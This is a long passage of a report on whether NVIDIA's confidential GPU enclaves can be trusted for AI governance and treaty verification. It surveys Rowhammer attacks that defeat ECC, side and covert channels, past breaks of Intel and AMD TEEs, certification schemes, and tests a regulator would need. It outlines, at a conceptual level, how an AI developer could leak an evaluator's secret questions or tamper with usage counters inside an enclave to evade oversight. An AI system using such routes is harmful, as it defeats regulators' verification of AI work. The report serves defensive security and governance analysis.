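In a July 2025 notice, NVIDIA responded to GPUHammer by urging customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC). TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the GPU generations the notice covered, including Hopper and Blackwell. On cards like the A6000, ECC takes up about 6% of the memory and can slow programs by up to 10%. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default.

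ECC stores extra check bits with the data, so that only some patterns of bits are valid. In a code of the type NVIDIA appears to use, any two valid patterns differ in at least four bits:

- After one flip, the original is still the nearest valid pattern, and the GPU restores it.
- After two flips, the GPU can tell that something is wrong but can't tell which pattern was the original.
- After three flips, the data may be one bit away from a wrong pattern. The GPU then flips a fourth bit to reach it and records a successful repair.

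The early attacks produced too few flips for two to land close together. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, produced far more by activating the rows next to their target much more often than the decoys. Their paper gives these rates, all with ECC off:

| Attack | Card | Flips per GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 |
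| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |

The number of flips matters for ECC because blocks with two flips become much more common as flips increase. The researchers infer that each 16-byte block has its own check bits, and a gigabyte contains N = 2²⁶ such blocks. If *n* flips land at random in a gigabyte, about n²/(2N) blocks receive two of them. For GPUHammer's 16 flips, the chance of even one such block is about two in a million. For GPUThor on the A5000, the formula gives about 1,060 such blocks per gigabyte. The researchers examined roughly a quarter of a gigabyte on that card and counted 306 double flips, compared with a predicted 265 or so. They also found two triple flips.

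The researchers then repeated the attack with ECC on, but only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them enable it. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports a takeover of all four cards with ECC on, which goes further than the paper.

On the A6000, they caused 94 double errors and one triple error across four sections of memory. Double errors occurred about once an hour, and each one crashed the GPU. Within 18 hours, after nine double errors in the same section, the card ran out of spare rows and marked itself as eligible for replacement.

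Both kinds of error also let an attacker take over the host. After a double error, running programs continue for about 10 milliseconds, long enough to take over a host with its IOMMU off. The triple error didn't trigger a crash, and the takeover then worked with the IOMMU on. Lin and colleagues needed about four days to find suitable cells and less than two minutes for the attack itself. Without ECC, the whole process took about a minute on each of the four cards. ECC therefore makes the attack much slower, but a four-day delay is little protection against someone who owns the card.

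NVIDIA issued a new notice on August 21, 2026, four days before the paper came out. The notice recommends using ECC and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and restricting untrusted programs, according to The Next Web. OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, reports NVIDIA's view that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the takeover of the host. That view is fair for the double errors, but the triple error got past the IOMMU. Monitoring also has limits, because the GPU's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

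As of early September 2026, the flaw had no patch. It also had no entry in the public CVE catalogue, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026). The researchers say that a complete fix needs new hardware, such as stronger error correction or memory that counts the activations of each row. Integrity tags on the page tables, like those that some processor TEEs keep for main memory, would also stop the page-table attacks. The team plans to release its attack code on November 15.

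### What neighbours on a GPU can learn

Programs that share a GPU can also spy on each other without changing anything, because their shared caches allow the kind of timing attack that a hostile host uses on a CPU. The GPUBreach paper cites two such studies, *Leaky DNN* (2020) and *Spy in the GPU Box* (2023), which recovered details of other users' machine-learning models.

The second study attacked systems with several GPUs, and *NVBleed* (2025) found side channels in NVLink, the connection between the GPUs. An attacker may therefore need only access to another GPU in the same server. Encrypting NVLink hides the data the GPUs send, but it may not hide how busy the link is.

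NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into partitions for different customers, each with its own share of the memory. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) showed that a program in one partition can still signal to a program in another through the translation buffers, which store recent page-table lookups so the GPU doesn't have to repeat them. The sender does this by changing how long those lookups take. This covert channel requires both programs to cooperate, so it doesn't let a stranger read someone's data. But software that handles an evaluator's secret questions could use such a channel to leak them to another partition.

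Defences can also leak information. *Not So Refreshing* (2025) used refresh management, a newer protection against Rowhammer, to attack GPUs. In the GPUThor tests, programs took noticeably longer to finish when ECC had corrected an error, so the attackers could tell that a hidden bit flip had occurred.

A chip's electromagnetic emissions vary with the work it does, so someone with a probe near the card could try to infer that work or recover a key without running a program on the GPU.

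### Would these attacks reach a GPU enclave?

An H100 in confidential mode differs from the broken workstation cards mainly in having stacked memory (HBM) inside the processor's package and serving only one VM at a time. The table shows how much testing supports each reason for thinking an enclave is safe.

| Reason to expect protection | What researchers have tested | What remains an assumption |
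| --- | --- | --- |
| HBM resists Rowhammer | No flips on an A100 or an A30 | The H100's newer HBM resists too, even against better attacks |
| Newer memory corrects errors inside the chip | Attackers have beaten similar correction in DDR5 | It holds in the H100's memory |
| One VM has the whole GPU | No Rowhammer test in confidential mode | Nobody hostile can run code inside the VM |
| No other customer shares the caches | Leaks and covert channels on ordinary GPUs | Confidential mode leaves no usable shared part |

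The evidence on HBM is encouraging but limited. The A100 was tested only against GPUHammer, the weakest of the attacks. GPUThor failed on the A30, which is a better sign, but that attack was designed around the defences in one kind of GDDR6 memory. It also failed on several other GPUs with GDDR6, so a failure may only mean that the pattern didn't suit the chip. On the A6000, improved methods raised the number of flips about 7,000-fold in a little over a year.

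HBM is also vulnerable in principle. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2, an older version, flipped after about 20,000 activations. The H100's memory corrects single errors inside the chip, which could hide flips from an ordinary test.

The GPUThor paper says that a takeover using a triple bit flip would still succeed on the A100 and later server GPUs, because these rely on the same level of error correction. This hasn't been demonstrated, and neither the GPUHammer nor the GPUThor team has produced a bit flip on HBM in a GPU.

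The argument from HBM also doesn't apply to every confidential GPU. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, has its memory outside the package. That memory is encrypted, which should make Rowhammer less precise. If the encryption works in blocks, as it does in server processors, one flipped bit would scramble the whole block. An attacker could still corrupt data this way, but would find it much harder to redirect a page table.

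Lin and colleagues argue in the GPUHammer paper that giving one VM the whole GPU should stop one cloud customer from attacking another, but they leave testing this to future work. The GPUBreach paper lists the effect of both confidential mode and Multi-Instance GPU as "Unknown". It also notes that confidential mode supports the memory feature the team used to position its page tables, so an attack on that mode mainly lacks a source of bit flips.

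This protection works best for a user like the hospital, which chooses all the software in its VM. It is weaker when two parties who don't trust each other share an enclave. In Google's pilot, for example, the developer could hide part of its code from the evaluator, as long as that part called only approved functions. Rowhammer needs only memory accesses, so a ban on sending data out wouldn't by itself prevent it, although a developer restricted to standard functions might struggle to produce the right access pattern. If the attack succeeded, the corrupted data would reach the driver inside the VM, where the evaluator's questions are also held.

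A company reporting on its own computing writes its own training code, so it wouldn't need to get around anyone's review. If a future GPU kept its usage counters in memory that this code could disturb, the company could try to alter the counters from inside its own enclave.

Exclusive use of a GPU does not protect against electromagnetic leaks. A company that owns its GPUs can take measurements for as long as it likes.

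## How independent testing has been done and what it found

Researchers have broken Intel's and AMD's TEEs many times, but nobody has published an attack that breaks the protections of a GPU in confidential mode. NVIDIA may have built a stronger product, or fewer people may have tried to break it, with less time and worse access. To judge between these explanations, a relying party needs to know how outsiders test TEEs and what each kind of testing tends to miss.

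### Reviews with the vendor's source code

Testers learn the most about a TEE when the vendor shows them the source code and answers their questions. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) describes how a Google team, working with AMD in this way, reviewed the security processor in AMD's Zen 3 servers. AMD gave the team its source code and production chips, according to Forshaw (2022). Tom's Hardware's *AMD, Google Partner in Unprecedented, EPYC Cybersecurity Effort* called this level of access seemingly unprecedented.

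Three reviews of Intel's TDX followed. Google's review of the first version considered 81 possible lines of attack (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*). Microsoft reviewed version 1.5, considered 29 lines of attack, and finished with two weeks of on-site work with Intel (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024, *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel*). Google reviewed version 1.5 in 2025 and published *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* in February 2026.

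| Review | Duration | Confirmed findings | Left out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google and AMD, 2022 | Several months | 19 issues | Tampering with memory traffic; deterministic encryption |
| Google and Intel, 2023 | 9 months | 10 vulnerabilities | Microcode; tests on real machines; SGX attestation |
| Microsoft and Intel, 2024 | 4 months | 6 vulnerabilities | MCHECK; SGX |
| Google and Intel, 2026 | Up to 6 months | 5 vulnerabilities | MCHECK; the SGX signing enclave; leaks through memory access patterns |

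The counts aren't directly comparable because the teams used different thresholds for calling a weakness a vulnerability. In the last review, for example, Google flagged 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements in addition to the vulnerabilities, according to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*.

Having the source code helped the reviewers find small mistakes with large effects. AMD's firmware used the same scratch memory for many jobs and didn't clear it in between. One command calculated a checksum over slightly more data than it should have, so the checksum included leftover bytes from another customer's VM. Cohen and colleagues arranged for 15 of those bytes to be known and one to be secret. The secret byte had only 256 possible values, so they could try each one until the checksum matched, then move on to the next byte. They recovered a VM's memory this way, along with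 parts of a key that identifies the machine. The flaw was in commands for the older SEV, which the same firmware still supported.

The team also ran fuzzers, which feed a system large numbers of unusual inputs, and used a public collection of difficult test cases to check cryptographic code. In another test, they plugged in a programmable card that answered the security processor's memory requests with false data. This let them switch on debugging in a protected SEV-SNP virtual machine whose owner had forbidden it.

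The worst flaw in the first version of TDX was in its start-up code, which handled interrupts incorrectly as it left a privileged mode. A hostile host could have run its own code in that mode and compromised every protected VM. Google Project Zero (2023) reports that Intel fixed all ten vulnerabilities before the final release. Customers never ran the flawed version, which is the best argument for invited reviews.

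Microsoft's most interesting finding was that a host could use live migration, which moves a running VM to another machine, to disguise a malicious VM as a legitimate one. A helper VM protects the data during migration, including the data that later goes into the attestation report. But a relying party could check whether the helper was honest only by using that same report. A host could therefore start a malicious VM with a malicious helper, "migrate" it on the same machine, and change its fingerprint to that of a legitimate VM. Intel fixed this by preventing migration from altering the record of which helper took part.

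The following year, Google found the flaw that let a host open a protected VM for debugging, which was in the same feature. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed several more vulnerabilities in TDX firmware, which could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. So three reviews by capable teams, with Intel's help, did not find every vulnerability.

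Intel's TDX keeps growing. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code, much of it for migrating VMs between machines, and a flaw in the migration code can affect even customers who never migrate a VM. Google's reviewers recommend letting the host switch off unused features for the whole machine and recording this in the attestation report. They also recommend replacing C with a language such as Rust, which prevents many memory errors.

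### What the invited reviewers missed

Some later attacks were similar to ones that Google had already examined. Cohen and colleagues tested whether a host could undo a recent write by discarding it from AMD's cache. The new value survived, which suggested that the method didn't work, but CacheWarp later succeeded with a similar one. Cohen and colleagues also warned that changing one of the entries that protect the ownership table could defeat SEV-SNP completely, and AMD closed the routes they had found to those entries. Three years later, Schlüter and Shinde reached the entries by another route in RMPocalypse.

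Something similar happened with memory routing. After the test with the false card, AMD made its firmware check how the chip directs memory requests. Fabricked, an attack published in 2026, targeted the same part of the chip. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time without physical access and let a host read a protected VM's memory and forge attestation reports.

Before TDX starts, a program called MCHECK verifies that the host has configured the machine safely, and all of TDX depends on it. Intel delivers MCHECK in encrypted form and didn't show the reviewers its source code. None of the three reviews covered that code, so the reviewers can't be blamed for missing any flaws in it. The 2026 assessment calls MCHECK "undocumented, closed source, and complex". Google's first two reviews also identified Rowhammer as a serious concern, but neither team tried the attack.

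The scope of a review often follows the vendor's threat model. Cohen and colleagues excluded physical tampering with memory and the repeated ciphertexts of deterministic encryption, because AMD's design didn't claim to address them. They concluded that AMD's firmware "meets a high security bar", which may have been fair for the attacks they considered. But TEE.fail used the excluded weaknesses three years later, so a relying party needs to read a review's exclusions along with its conclusion.

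Google and Microsoft aren't fully independent either, since both sell confidential VMs that run on these processors. This gives them a good reason to look for flaws before they deploy a chip, and they have published embarrassing ones. It also gives them an interest in customers trusting the result. *Securing the Unseen* (Cohen and Eads, 2023) compares the reviewers' role to an auditor's. But a regulator checking an AI company that runs its own cloud couldn't rely on that company to audit the hardware.

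### Research without an invitation

University researchers usually buy or rent a machine and work out from the outside how it behaves. They can choose their own targets and ignore the vendor's threat model. Researchers working this way found Foreshadow, built cheap interposers and caused voltage faults in AMD's security processor. Vendors had placed some of these attacks out of scope, so a team invited by the vendor might never have tried them.

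Outside researchers miss things too. They may spend months learning what an engineer at the company could tell them in an afternoon. They also need results that a conference will accept, and conferences favor new kinds of attack over another ordinary bug in the same firmware. And they can test only the hardware they can get. GPUThor, for instance, couldn't test error correction on its three rented cards.

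Such researchers can still get some help from the vendor or from an earlier review. Microsoft's team wrote and publicly released Cornelius, an emulator that runs TDX's software without a TDX processor. The 2023 reviewers had no test machine, but Google's team built a toolkit for running TDX operations on a real one, which let them demonstrate their attacks instead of only arguing from the code.

### Certification by laboratories

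A vendor can also pay an accredited laboratory to check a product against a published standard. For cryptographic modules, the parts that encrypt data and hold keys, the main American standard is FIPS 140-3. The laboratory sends its test report to NIST's validation programme, which reviews it and issues the certificate.

The H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate at Level 2, the second of four levels, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA obtain it. At Level 2, physical tampering should leave visible signs, but the standard doesn't require tests at abnormal voltages and temperatures until Level 3. The certificate is therefore useful evidence that NVIDIA implemented its cryptography correctly, but little evidence about whether someone could take over the GPU's security processor with a voltage drop, as researchers did with AMD's.

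More demanding certificates exist. IBM's 4758, a secure computer on a card from the late 1990s, reached Level 4 of an earlier version of the standard. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, explains that the card erased its keys if someone opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures. That protection is much closer to what a regulator would need when the company being checked holds the hardware, though the 4758 was far simpler than a modern GPU.

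Common Criteria, an international scheme, covers whole products as well as cryptography. The vendor writes a document that defines what the product protects and against whom, and a laboratory tests those claims. An accurate certificate can therefore leave out the attack that worries a relying party. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records a certificate for NVIDIA's car software, with vulnerability testing at the third of five levels. That certificate doesn't cover confidential GPUs.

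The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, runs a scheme for security reviews of firmware. Its *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists processors and GPUs among the devices that need these reviews. Each review starts from a threat model and ends with a short public report and a longer confidential one for the vendor. NCC Group, a security company that carries out the reviews, stresses that nobody passes or fails. When a vendor changes its firmware, the reviewers can examine the changes without starting again.

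Scope 3, the most thorough version of the scheme, covers physical attacks. For parts such as the root of trust, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends reviewing the circuit design, measuring physical side channels, and injecting faults. Of the certification schemes discussed here, this one best fits the problems in security processors. But a relying party would have to check which scope the reviewers used, and would normally see only the short report.

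### Bounties, research environments and open designs

Bug bounties pay researchers for flaws they report. SecurityWeek reported in a headline from around the time of the first TDX review that Intel had paid over $4.1 million since 2017. Bounties attract people the vendor would never have hired, but they don't pay for months of unsuccessful work. Google paid the GPUBreach team $600, which wouldn't have covered much of its research. NVIDIA invites reports through a web form and thanks contributors by name.

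Apple has gone further with Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process AI requests from its devices. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple lists every production version of the software in a public log, and devices won't send data to a server whose measurements don't match the log. Apple also provides a virtual research environment where outsiders can run the software and test Apple's claims. Together, these measures make it hard for Apple to secretly give one user an altered version. But the research environment is a virtual machine, so outsiders can't use it to test the physical chip's resistance to probes or voltage faults.

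Open designs let outsiders examine the root of trust. Google and the non-profit lowRISC began OpenTitan in 2019, and AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra in 2022. Both projects publish their circuit designs and firmware, so researchers can simulate faults before anyone makes a chip. But researchers can't tell from a design whether the factory followed it or whether the vendor connected the root of trust safely to the rest of the processor. Publishing code also doesn't guarantee that anyone will find its flaws. The TDX 1.5 code was already public when Google began its second TDX review.

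### How long each TEE lasted

If few published flaws were a sign of strength, it would help to know how soon researchers broke the older TEEs.

| TEE | Release | First serious public break | Found by | Could software fix it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGX | 2015 | Foreshadow, 2018 | Two academic teams | Yes, with microcode and operating system updates |
| SEV-SNP | 2021 | CipherLeaks, 2021 | Academic researchers | Partly; AMD protected the saved registers |
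| TDX | 2023 | Heckler, 2024 | Academic researchers | Yes, with Linux updates |
| GPU-CC | 2024 | None of the GPU's own protections | – | – |

Choosing a "first serious break" takes some judgement. Unmitigated Risk dates the first side-channel attacks on SGX to 2017. Tenable's *CVE-2020-12966* (2022) rates the CipherLeaks flaw as only medium severity, so others might start with CacheWarp in 2023. TEE.fail defeated only Intel's attestation, so it does not count as a break of GPU-CC. The release date of GPU-CC is also slightly uncertain. McDowell (2024), writing on April 30, says that NVIDIA made it generally available that week, a little before the June date given earlier.

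Based on these dates, GPU-CC has gone nearly two and a half years without a serious break. SEV-SNP lasted less than a year, TDX a few months after it became widely available, and SGX about three years. NVIDIA's record looks good by comparison, which may be because the encryption on the PCIe link provides freshness, which server memory encryption lacks, and because the GPU's own memory is hard to reach.

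Researchers had more earlier work to draw on for SEV-SNP and TDX than for GPU-CC. They had been attacking SEV since 2016 and SGX since 2015, and many of their methods, such as single-stepping, carried over to the new designs. GPU-CC was the first commercial product of its kind.

The security of GPU-CC has also received less attention than that of SEV-SNP or TDX. Gu and colleagues cite eight publications on flaws in SEV-SNP and four on TDX. For GPU-CC, they cite six papers on improving its performance but no earlier study that tested its security. They also couldn't read the GPU's firmware, whereas Google's reviewers had read AMD's and Intel's.

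A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The three TDX reviews found 21 vulnerabilities in about 19 months, or 1.1 a month. Suppose that GPU-CC has as many flaws as TDX and that reviewers find them at random at the same rate. The chance of finding none in *t* months is then

P(none) = e^(−1.1t).

If all outside work on GPU-CC so far amounts to two weeks of such a review, a product as flawed as TDX would have a chance of e^(−0.55), or about 58%, of a clean record. After nine months of full access, that chance would be about 1 in 20,000, so a clean record would be strong evidence that GPU-CC is better than TDX. The two weeks are only a guess, and real flaws get harder to find as reviewers fix the easy ones. But the count of published flaws means little without some estimate of the effort spent looking for them.

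Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware than Intel did between 2023 and 2025. The difference might reflect better engineering at Intel, how many people examined each product, or how each company reports flaws. Aktas and colleagues note that the ten TDX flaws they found before release would not get public CVE numbers, so a comparison based on CVE entries would leave them out.

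### What a test result can show

Intel and AMD could reasonably say that their long lists of flaws show that testing works, because they fixed many of the flaws researchers found and customers can require the fixed versions. A TEE with 20 repaired flaws may be safer than one that nobody has examined. This argument is strong for firmware mistakes, but it doesn't apply to interposer attacks, which the vendors don't plan to fix.

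No amount of testing can prove that a product has no flaws, but testers can make a clean result more informative by publishing what they tried. In the 2026 assessment, Google's team considered whether a host could make TDX encrypt the same memory twice with the same counter value during migration, which would reveal whether the contents had changed. The counter would first have to go through all 2⁶⁴ values. The team estimated that each call to TDX would advance it by 512 steps and take 10,000 processor cycles, so on a 5 GHz processor the attack would need

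(2⁶⁴ ÷ 512) × 10,000 ÷ (5 × 10⁹) seconds,

or about 2,285 years. A relying party can check this reasoning and see which attack it rules out. It can't do that with a statement that reviewers "found no significant issues".

Vendors have legitimate secrets, including designs that competitors would like to copy, but the invited reviews show that they can share confidential material with outside testers without publishing all of it. Intel gave Google's first team private documents, let it publish a detailed report, and later released most of the code the team had read. Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen, in *Security through collaboration*, report that AMD was working towards open-source security firmware, and AMD has since published part of it. NVIDIA could allow a similar review under a confidentiality agreement without releasing its firmware.

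### Language models as reviewers

Google's 2026 assessment also gives the best evidence so far of AI finding flaws in TEE firmware. The reviewers asked Gemini to search 97 functions in the TDX software for code that could leak secrets through transient execution. The search took about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports, almost half of them duplicates. After three days of sorting, the team had 16 patterns worth considering:

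- Intel had already protected nine.
- Five were new and affected security. They led to three CVE entries, each with a severity of 4.1 out of 10.
- Two would be dangerous only on processors that behave differently from Intel's current ones.

Gemini was worse at finding other kinds of memory errors. It sometimes missed a safety check on the line just before the code it flagged. It also misapplied the threat model, for example by reporting leaks of memory that the host could already read. Having Gemini check a report in a new session worked better than having it do so in the original conversation. The full source code was slightly too long for the model, so the team supplied it in pieces.

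Finding three of the five vulnerabilities in the assessment took a few hours of computing and a few days of expert work. The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro, an AI model from 2025, and newer models would probably need less help. Such models make a thorough review less work for anyone who has the source code. Outsiders can't review NVIDIA's firmware this way because it is encrypted, but NVIDIA can, and so could an attacker who stole the code.

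### Coordinated disclosure and its delays

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. Researchers therefore usually report it to the company privately and wait while the company prepares a fix, a practice known as coordinated or responsible disclosure. Cutress (2019), in *Vulnerability in AMD’s Secure Encrypted Virtualization for EPYC*, explains that researchers set a time limit partly so that the company can't hide the problem.

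Flaws in TEEs often stay private for months after they are reported. AMD had about four months to deal with the microcode flaw and eight months for RMPocalypse. Google examined TDX 1.5 in the second and third quarters of 2025, Intel sent fixed software to its customers between September and December, and the flaws were made public on February 10, 2026. Intel told Google it waited because cloud companies need months to test an update to such a privileged part of the machine, and because their customers' systems may reject the updated servers unless the customers have time to change which versions they accept.

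These are good reasons in ordinary cloud computing, where the cloud company and its customers both want the fix, but the delay is more awkward for a regulator. Intel planned to wait until after the public announcement before starting the process that lets relying parties check for the TDX update. Until then, the companies running the machines could know about a serious flaw while the people relying on their attestation reports did not. A company that wanted to cheat would have had several months to use the flaw before the regulator knew to look for it.

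Delaying publication doesn't help much when the vendor won't fix the flaw. Intel told Hornetz and colleagues that developers could prevent the prompt leak by following its guidance on side channels. AMD, which also saw the paper, told customers that its techniques were already known and outside AMD's threat model. In such cases, relying parties can protect themselves only if the flaw is published, even though publication also shows attackers what to try.

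## What to test before governance relies on a GPU enclave

Few outsiders have tested NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, so a regulator or treaty inspector would want more tests before relying on a GPU enclave's reports. The failures of Intel's and AMD's TEEs show where to start. Baker and colleagues divide the work on each layer, from the software down to the circuits, into four steps: the maker discloses the design, outsiders confirm that the product matches it, they search the product for flaws, and someone then repairs the flaws or stops relying on that layer.

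The table applies this to the claims a relying party needs. In the last column, "new" marks a suggestion based on the failures described earlier and not on any published proposal. The location test uses a method from *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026).

| Claim | Test | Access needed | What counts as failure | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can extract the device key | Disturb the chip's voltage, measure its power use and emissions, probe opened chips | Dozens of sample chips, the start-up code, a specialist laboratory | Testers recover the key or get a false report signed | Attacks on AMD's security processor; new for NVIDIA's |
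| Only approved firmware starts | Review the source code; try to load altered or outdated firmware | Source code, build tools, sample chips | Other firmware runs and the report doesn't show it | Review: Baker and colleagues; loading tests: new |
| The evidence comes from this GPU in this machine | Present a genuine report from another server; relay a whole connection | Two servers and the relying party's software | The relying party accepts it | Adapted from TEE.fail and the research on relay attacks |
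| The machine is in this place | Identify the chip by its physical quirks and time the reply | Chips that someone registered before sale | A chip somewhere else passes | Tee and Happel |
| Links between GPUs are protected | Record, alter and replay the traffic; swap a switch | A server with several GPUs, probes, NVIDIA's help | Testers read data, or change it unnoticed | New |
| Someone would detect a compromise and revoke the key | Sign false reports with a key that only the testers know is lost | A chip with a known key, NVIDIA's revocation service | Relying parties still accept the key after an agreed deadline | New |

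Hardware on sale has already failed two of these tests. Hopper's NVLink traffic is unencrypted, and TEE.fail used a GPU attestation report from another computer.

### What the tests involve

The most useful test of the key and the firmware is probably to disturb the GPU's power supply as it starts, which is how researchers took over AMD's security processor. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes such an attack on a chip from the A100's generation. A researcher wrote to fuses that NVIDIA had locked, turning an 8 GB mining card into one with up to 80 GB. She says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra designed the circuit board she used. The article mentions no stolen keys, the chip predates confidential mode, and writing to a fuse is different from reading a secret out of one. But the H100 also keeps its device key in fuses, which is a good reason to try the same kind of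 attack on it.

A failed attack is informative only if the testers say how long they tried. If an attack takes an average time *T* to succeed, the chance of seeing no success in time *t* is

P(none) = e^(−t/T).

When *t* = 3*T*, this is about 5%. To rule out with 95% confidence an attack that takes a month on average, testers therefore need three months of failed attempts, which 30 chips tested in parallel could provide in three days. The result covers only the voltages and timings they tried. Finding settings that work is harder, and testers who have the start-up code should find them sooner.

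NVIDIA's latest white paper, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), says that the GPU will "always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware" and that nobody can change the firmware between loading and the next reset. This claim is precise enough to test, but old firmware with a known flaw could satisfy it, so testers should also try to reinstall such firmware. A regulator also needs the right firmware to be running all the time, not just when the regulator asks for a report. To check this, Baker and colleagues suggest requesting attestation at random times, installing an electricity meter, or building a counter into the chip that reveals when someone has swapped the firmware.

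Testers can mix genuine reports from two servers to check that the system rejects evidence that doesn't belong together. Asad and Grunseid write that the GPU releases its session keys only after the chain of evidence checks out, so a mixed set should leave the GPU unusable. Relay attacks call for formal analysis as well as experiments. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that SEAT, an internet standards group, is now making formal verification part of its work.

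Timing a signed reply shows where the key is, which helps only if the key is still in the chip. Tee and Happel identify the chip itself by small manufacturing differences. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The verifying server sends a new number each time, which changes the race and prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. On 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better match from two runs identified it every time.

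Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, though, which is a long time at the speed of light. An owner who got the answer Δt sooner could move the chip farther away by

d = c·Δt/2

without the reply arriving late. Running the program just 1% faster would save 0.029 seconds, enough for about 4,300 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that faster computation could defeat the method, and they haven't yet tested it on large numbers of chips or at different temperatures. In its present form, it looks more useful to an inspector who is standing beside a server and wants to know whether the GPU is the one on the register.

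Testing the links between GPUs requires good probes, and probably some help from NVIDIA, because the data moves so fast. In the eight-GPU Hopper mode, attestation covers the configuration of the NVLink switches as well as the GPUs, so a tester should reconfigure a switch and see whether the report changes. O'Gara and colleagues suggest also using encrypted links to show which chips belong to a cluster. To test that, a tester could connect an extra GPU and check whether it appears in the evidence. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises confidential computing at nearly full speed across a whole rack with the new Vera Rubin NVL72. A frontier training run needs many racks, so the tests would have to cover the network between them too.

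The revocation test is a drill in which NVIDIA would give the testers a chip whose key they know, and they would mix false reports with genuine ones without warning the regulator. They would then measure how long it takes for someone to become suspicious, for NVIDIA to revoke the key, and for every relying party to refuse it. Someone imitating a careful thief would sign only plausible reports, so people might never become suspicious. In that case, the regulator would know that it needs a way to catch cheating that doesn't depend on the chip.

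### Who could do the testing

Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Many of the security experts in the same interviews said the treaty scenario differs from the threats they normally consider. They usually trust at least one of the chip's designer, its manufacturer and the cloud company, but a government could make all three work together.

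National laboratories are the best candidates to carry out physical attack tests. They can afford the ion beams and laser microscopes that Tee and Happel name as ways to extract keys, and a vendor may be more willing to show its source code to staff with security clearances. But a government that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret for its own spies to use. Before the work begins, a regulator should ask for a commitment to report every flaw found.

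AI security institutes know what evaluators and regulators need, and the UK's institute took part in the first enclave trial. The institutes are probably better suited to choosing tests and judging results than to opening chips. University researchers have the best public record of breaking TEEs and the strongest reasons to publish, but a thorough test of an eight-GPU server could easily exceed their budgets.

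For a treaty, each side would want its own experts to test the hardware. Each state has a reason to hide its best attack from a joint team, since it could use that attack to cheat later. It would be safer for the two sides to test separately on their own samples, and to use the hardware only if both approve it. Even then, each side should assume that the other may know of a flaw it hasn't reported.

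Baker and colleagues recommend starting with prototypes and pilot programmes, then bringing in the best attackers, and only then manufacturing at scale. They mention intelligence agencies and an international competition run by NIST as ways to organise the attacks. This order makes sense because there are few attackers that skilled, and fixing a flaw in a prototype costs much less than fixing it in a million chips.

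### When a state trusts neither the designer nor the manufacturer

Ordinary testing looks for mistakes. If China were checking American data centres full of NVIDIA chips, its inspectors would also have to look for weaknesses that someone had put there on purpose. Baker and colleagues outline how they might do it:

1. NVIDIA discloses the design, or at least the design of the security processors.
2. The inspectors pick some chips at random, remove their layers one by one, and photograph each layer with an electron microscope.
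3. They compare the photographs with the disclosed layout, and the layout with the circuit it is supposed to implement.
4. They check that the circuit itself contains no backdoor.
5. They read the first start-up code directly from the chip's memory, because malicious firmware could lie when it reports on itself.

The chip industry already uses these methods to investigate faults and settle patent disputes. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but several teams could work on different chips at once and examine only the parts that matter for security.

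Taking a chip apart destroys it, so inspectors can check only a sample. If a fraction *f* of the chips contain a backdoor, the chance of finding at least one by examining *n* chips is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips have a backdoor, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume, the sample would cost $9 million, which a state could afford. But if someone has altered only 10 chips out of 100,000, a sample of the same size has a 3% chance of including one. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch a backdoor in a whole production line, but inspectors would need seals and cameras to catch a few chips that the operator has swapped in later.

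Keys are even harder to test, because NVIDIA says it destroys its copies of each GPU's private key, and no examination of the chip can confirm that. One remedy would be to have the chip generate a new key after delivery, using random numbers from both sides. Baker and colleagues add that the designer could sign malicious firmware, so the other side needs a way to revoke the designer's signing key. The designer could also understate the chip's speed to make a large training run look small. Inspectors could catch a large understatement by comparing the chip with one they already know.

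NVIDIA has little commercial reason to disclose so much about a GPU that it sells to everyone. A small, separate security device that both sides help design would be much easier to check in this way.

### What testers need from the vendor

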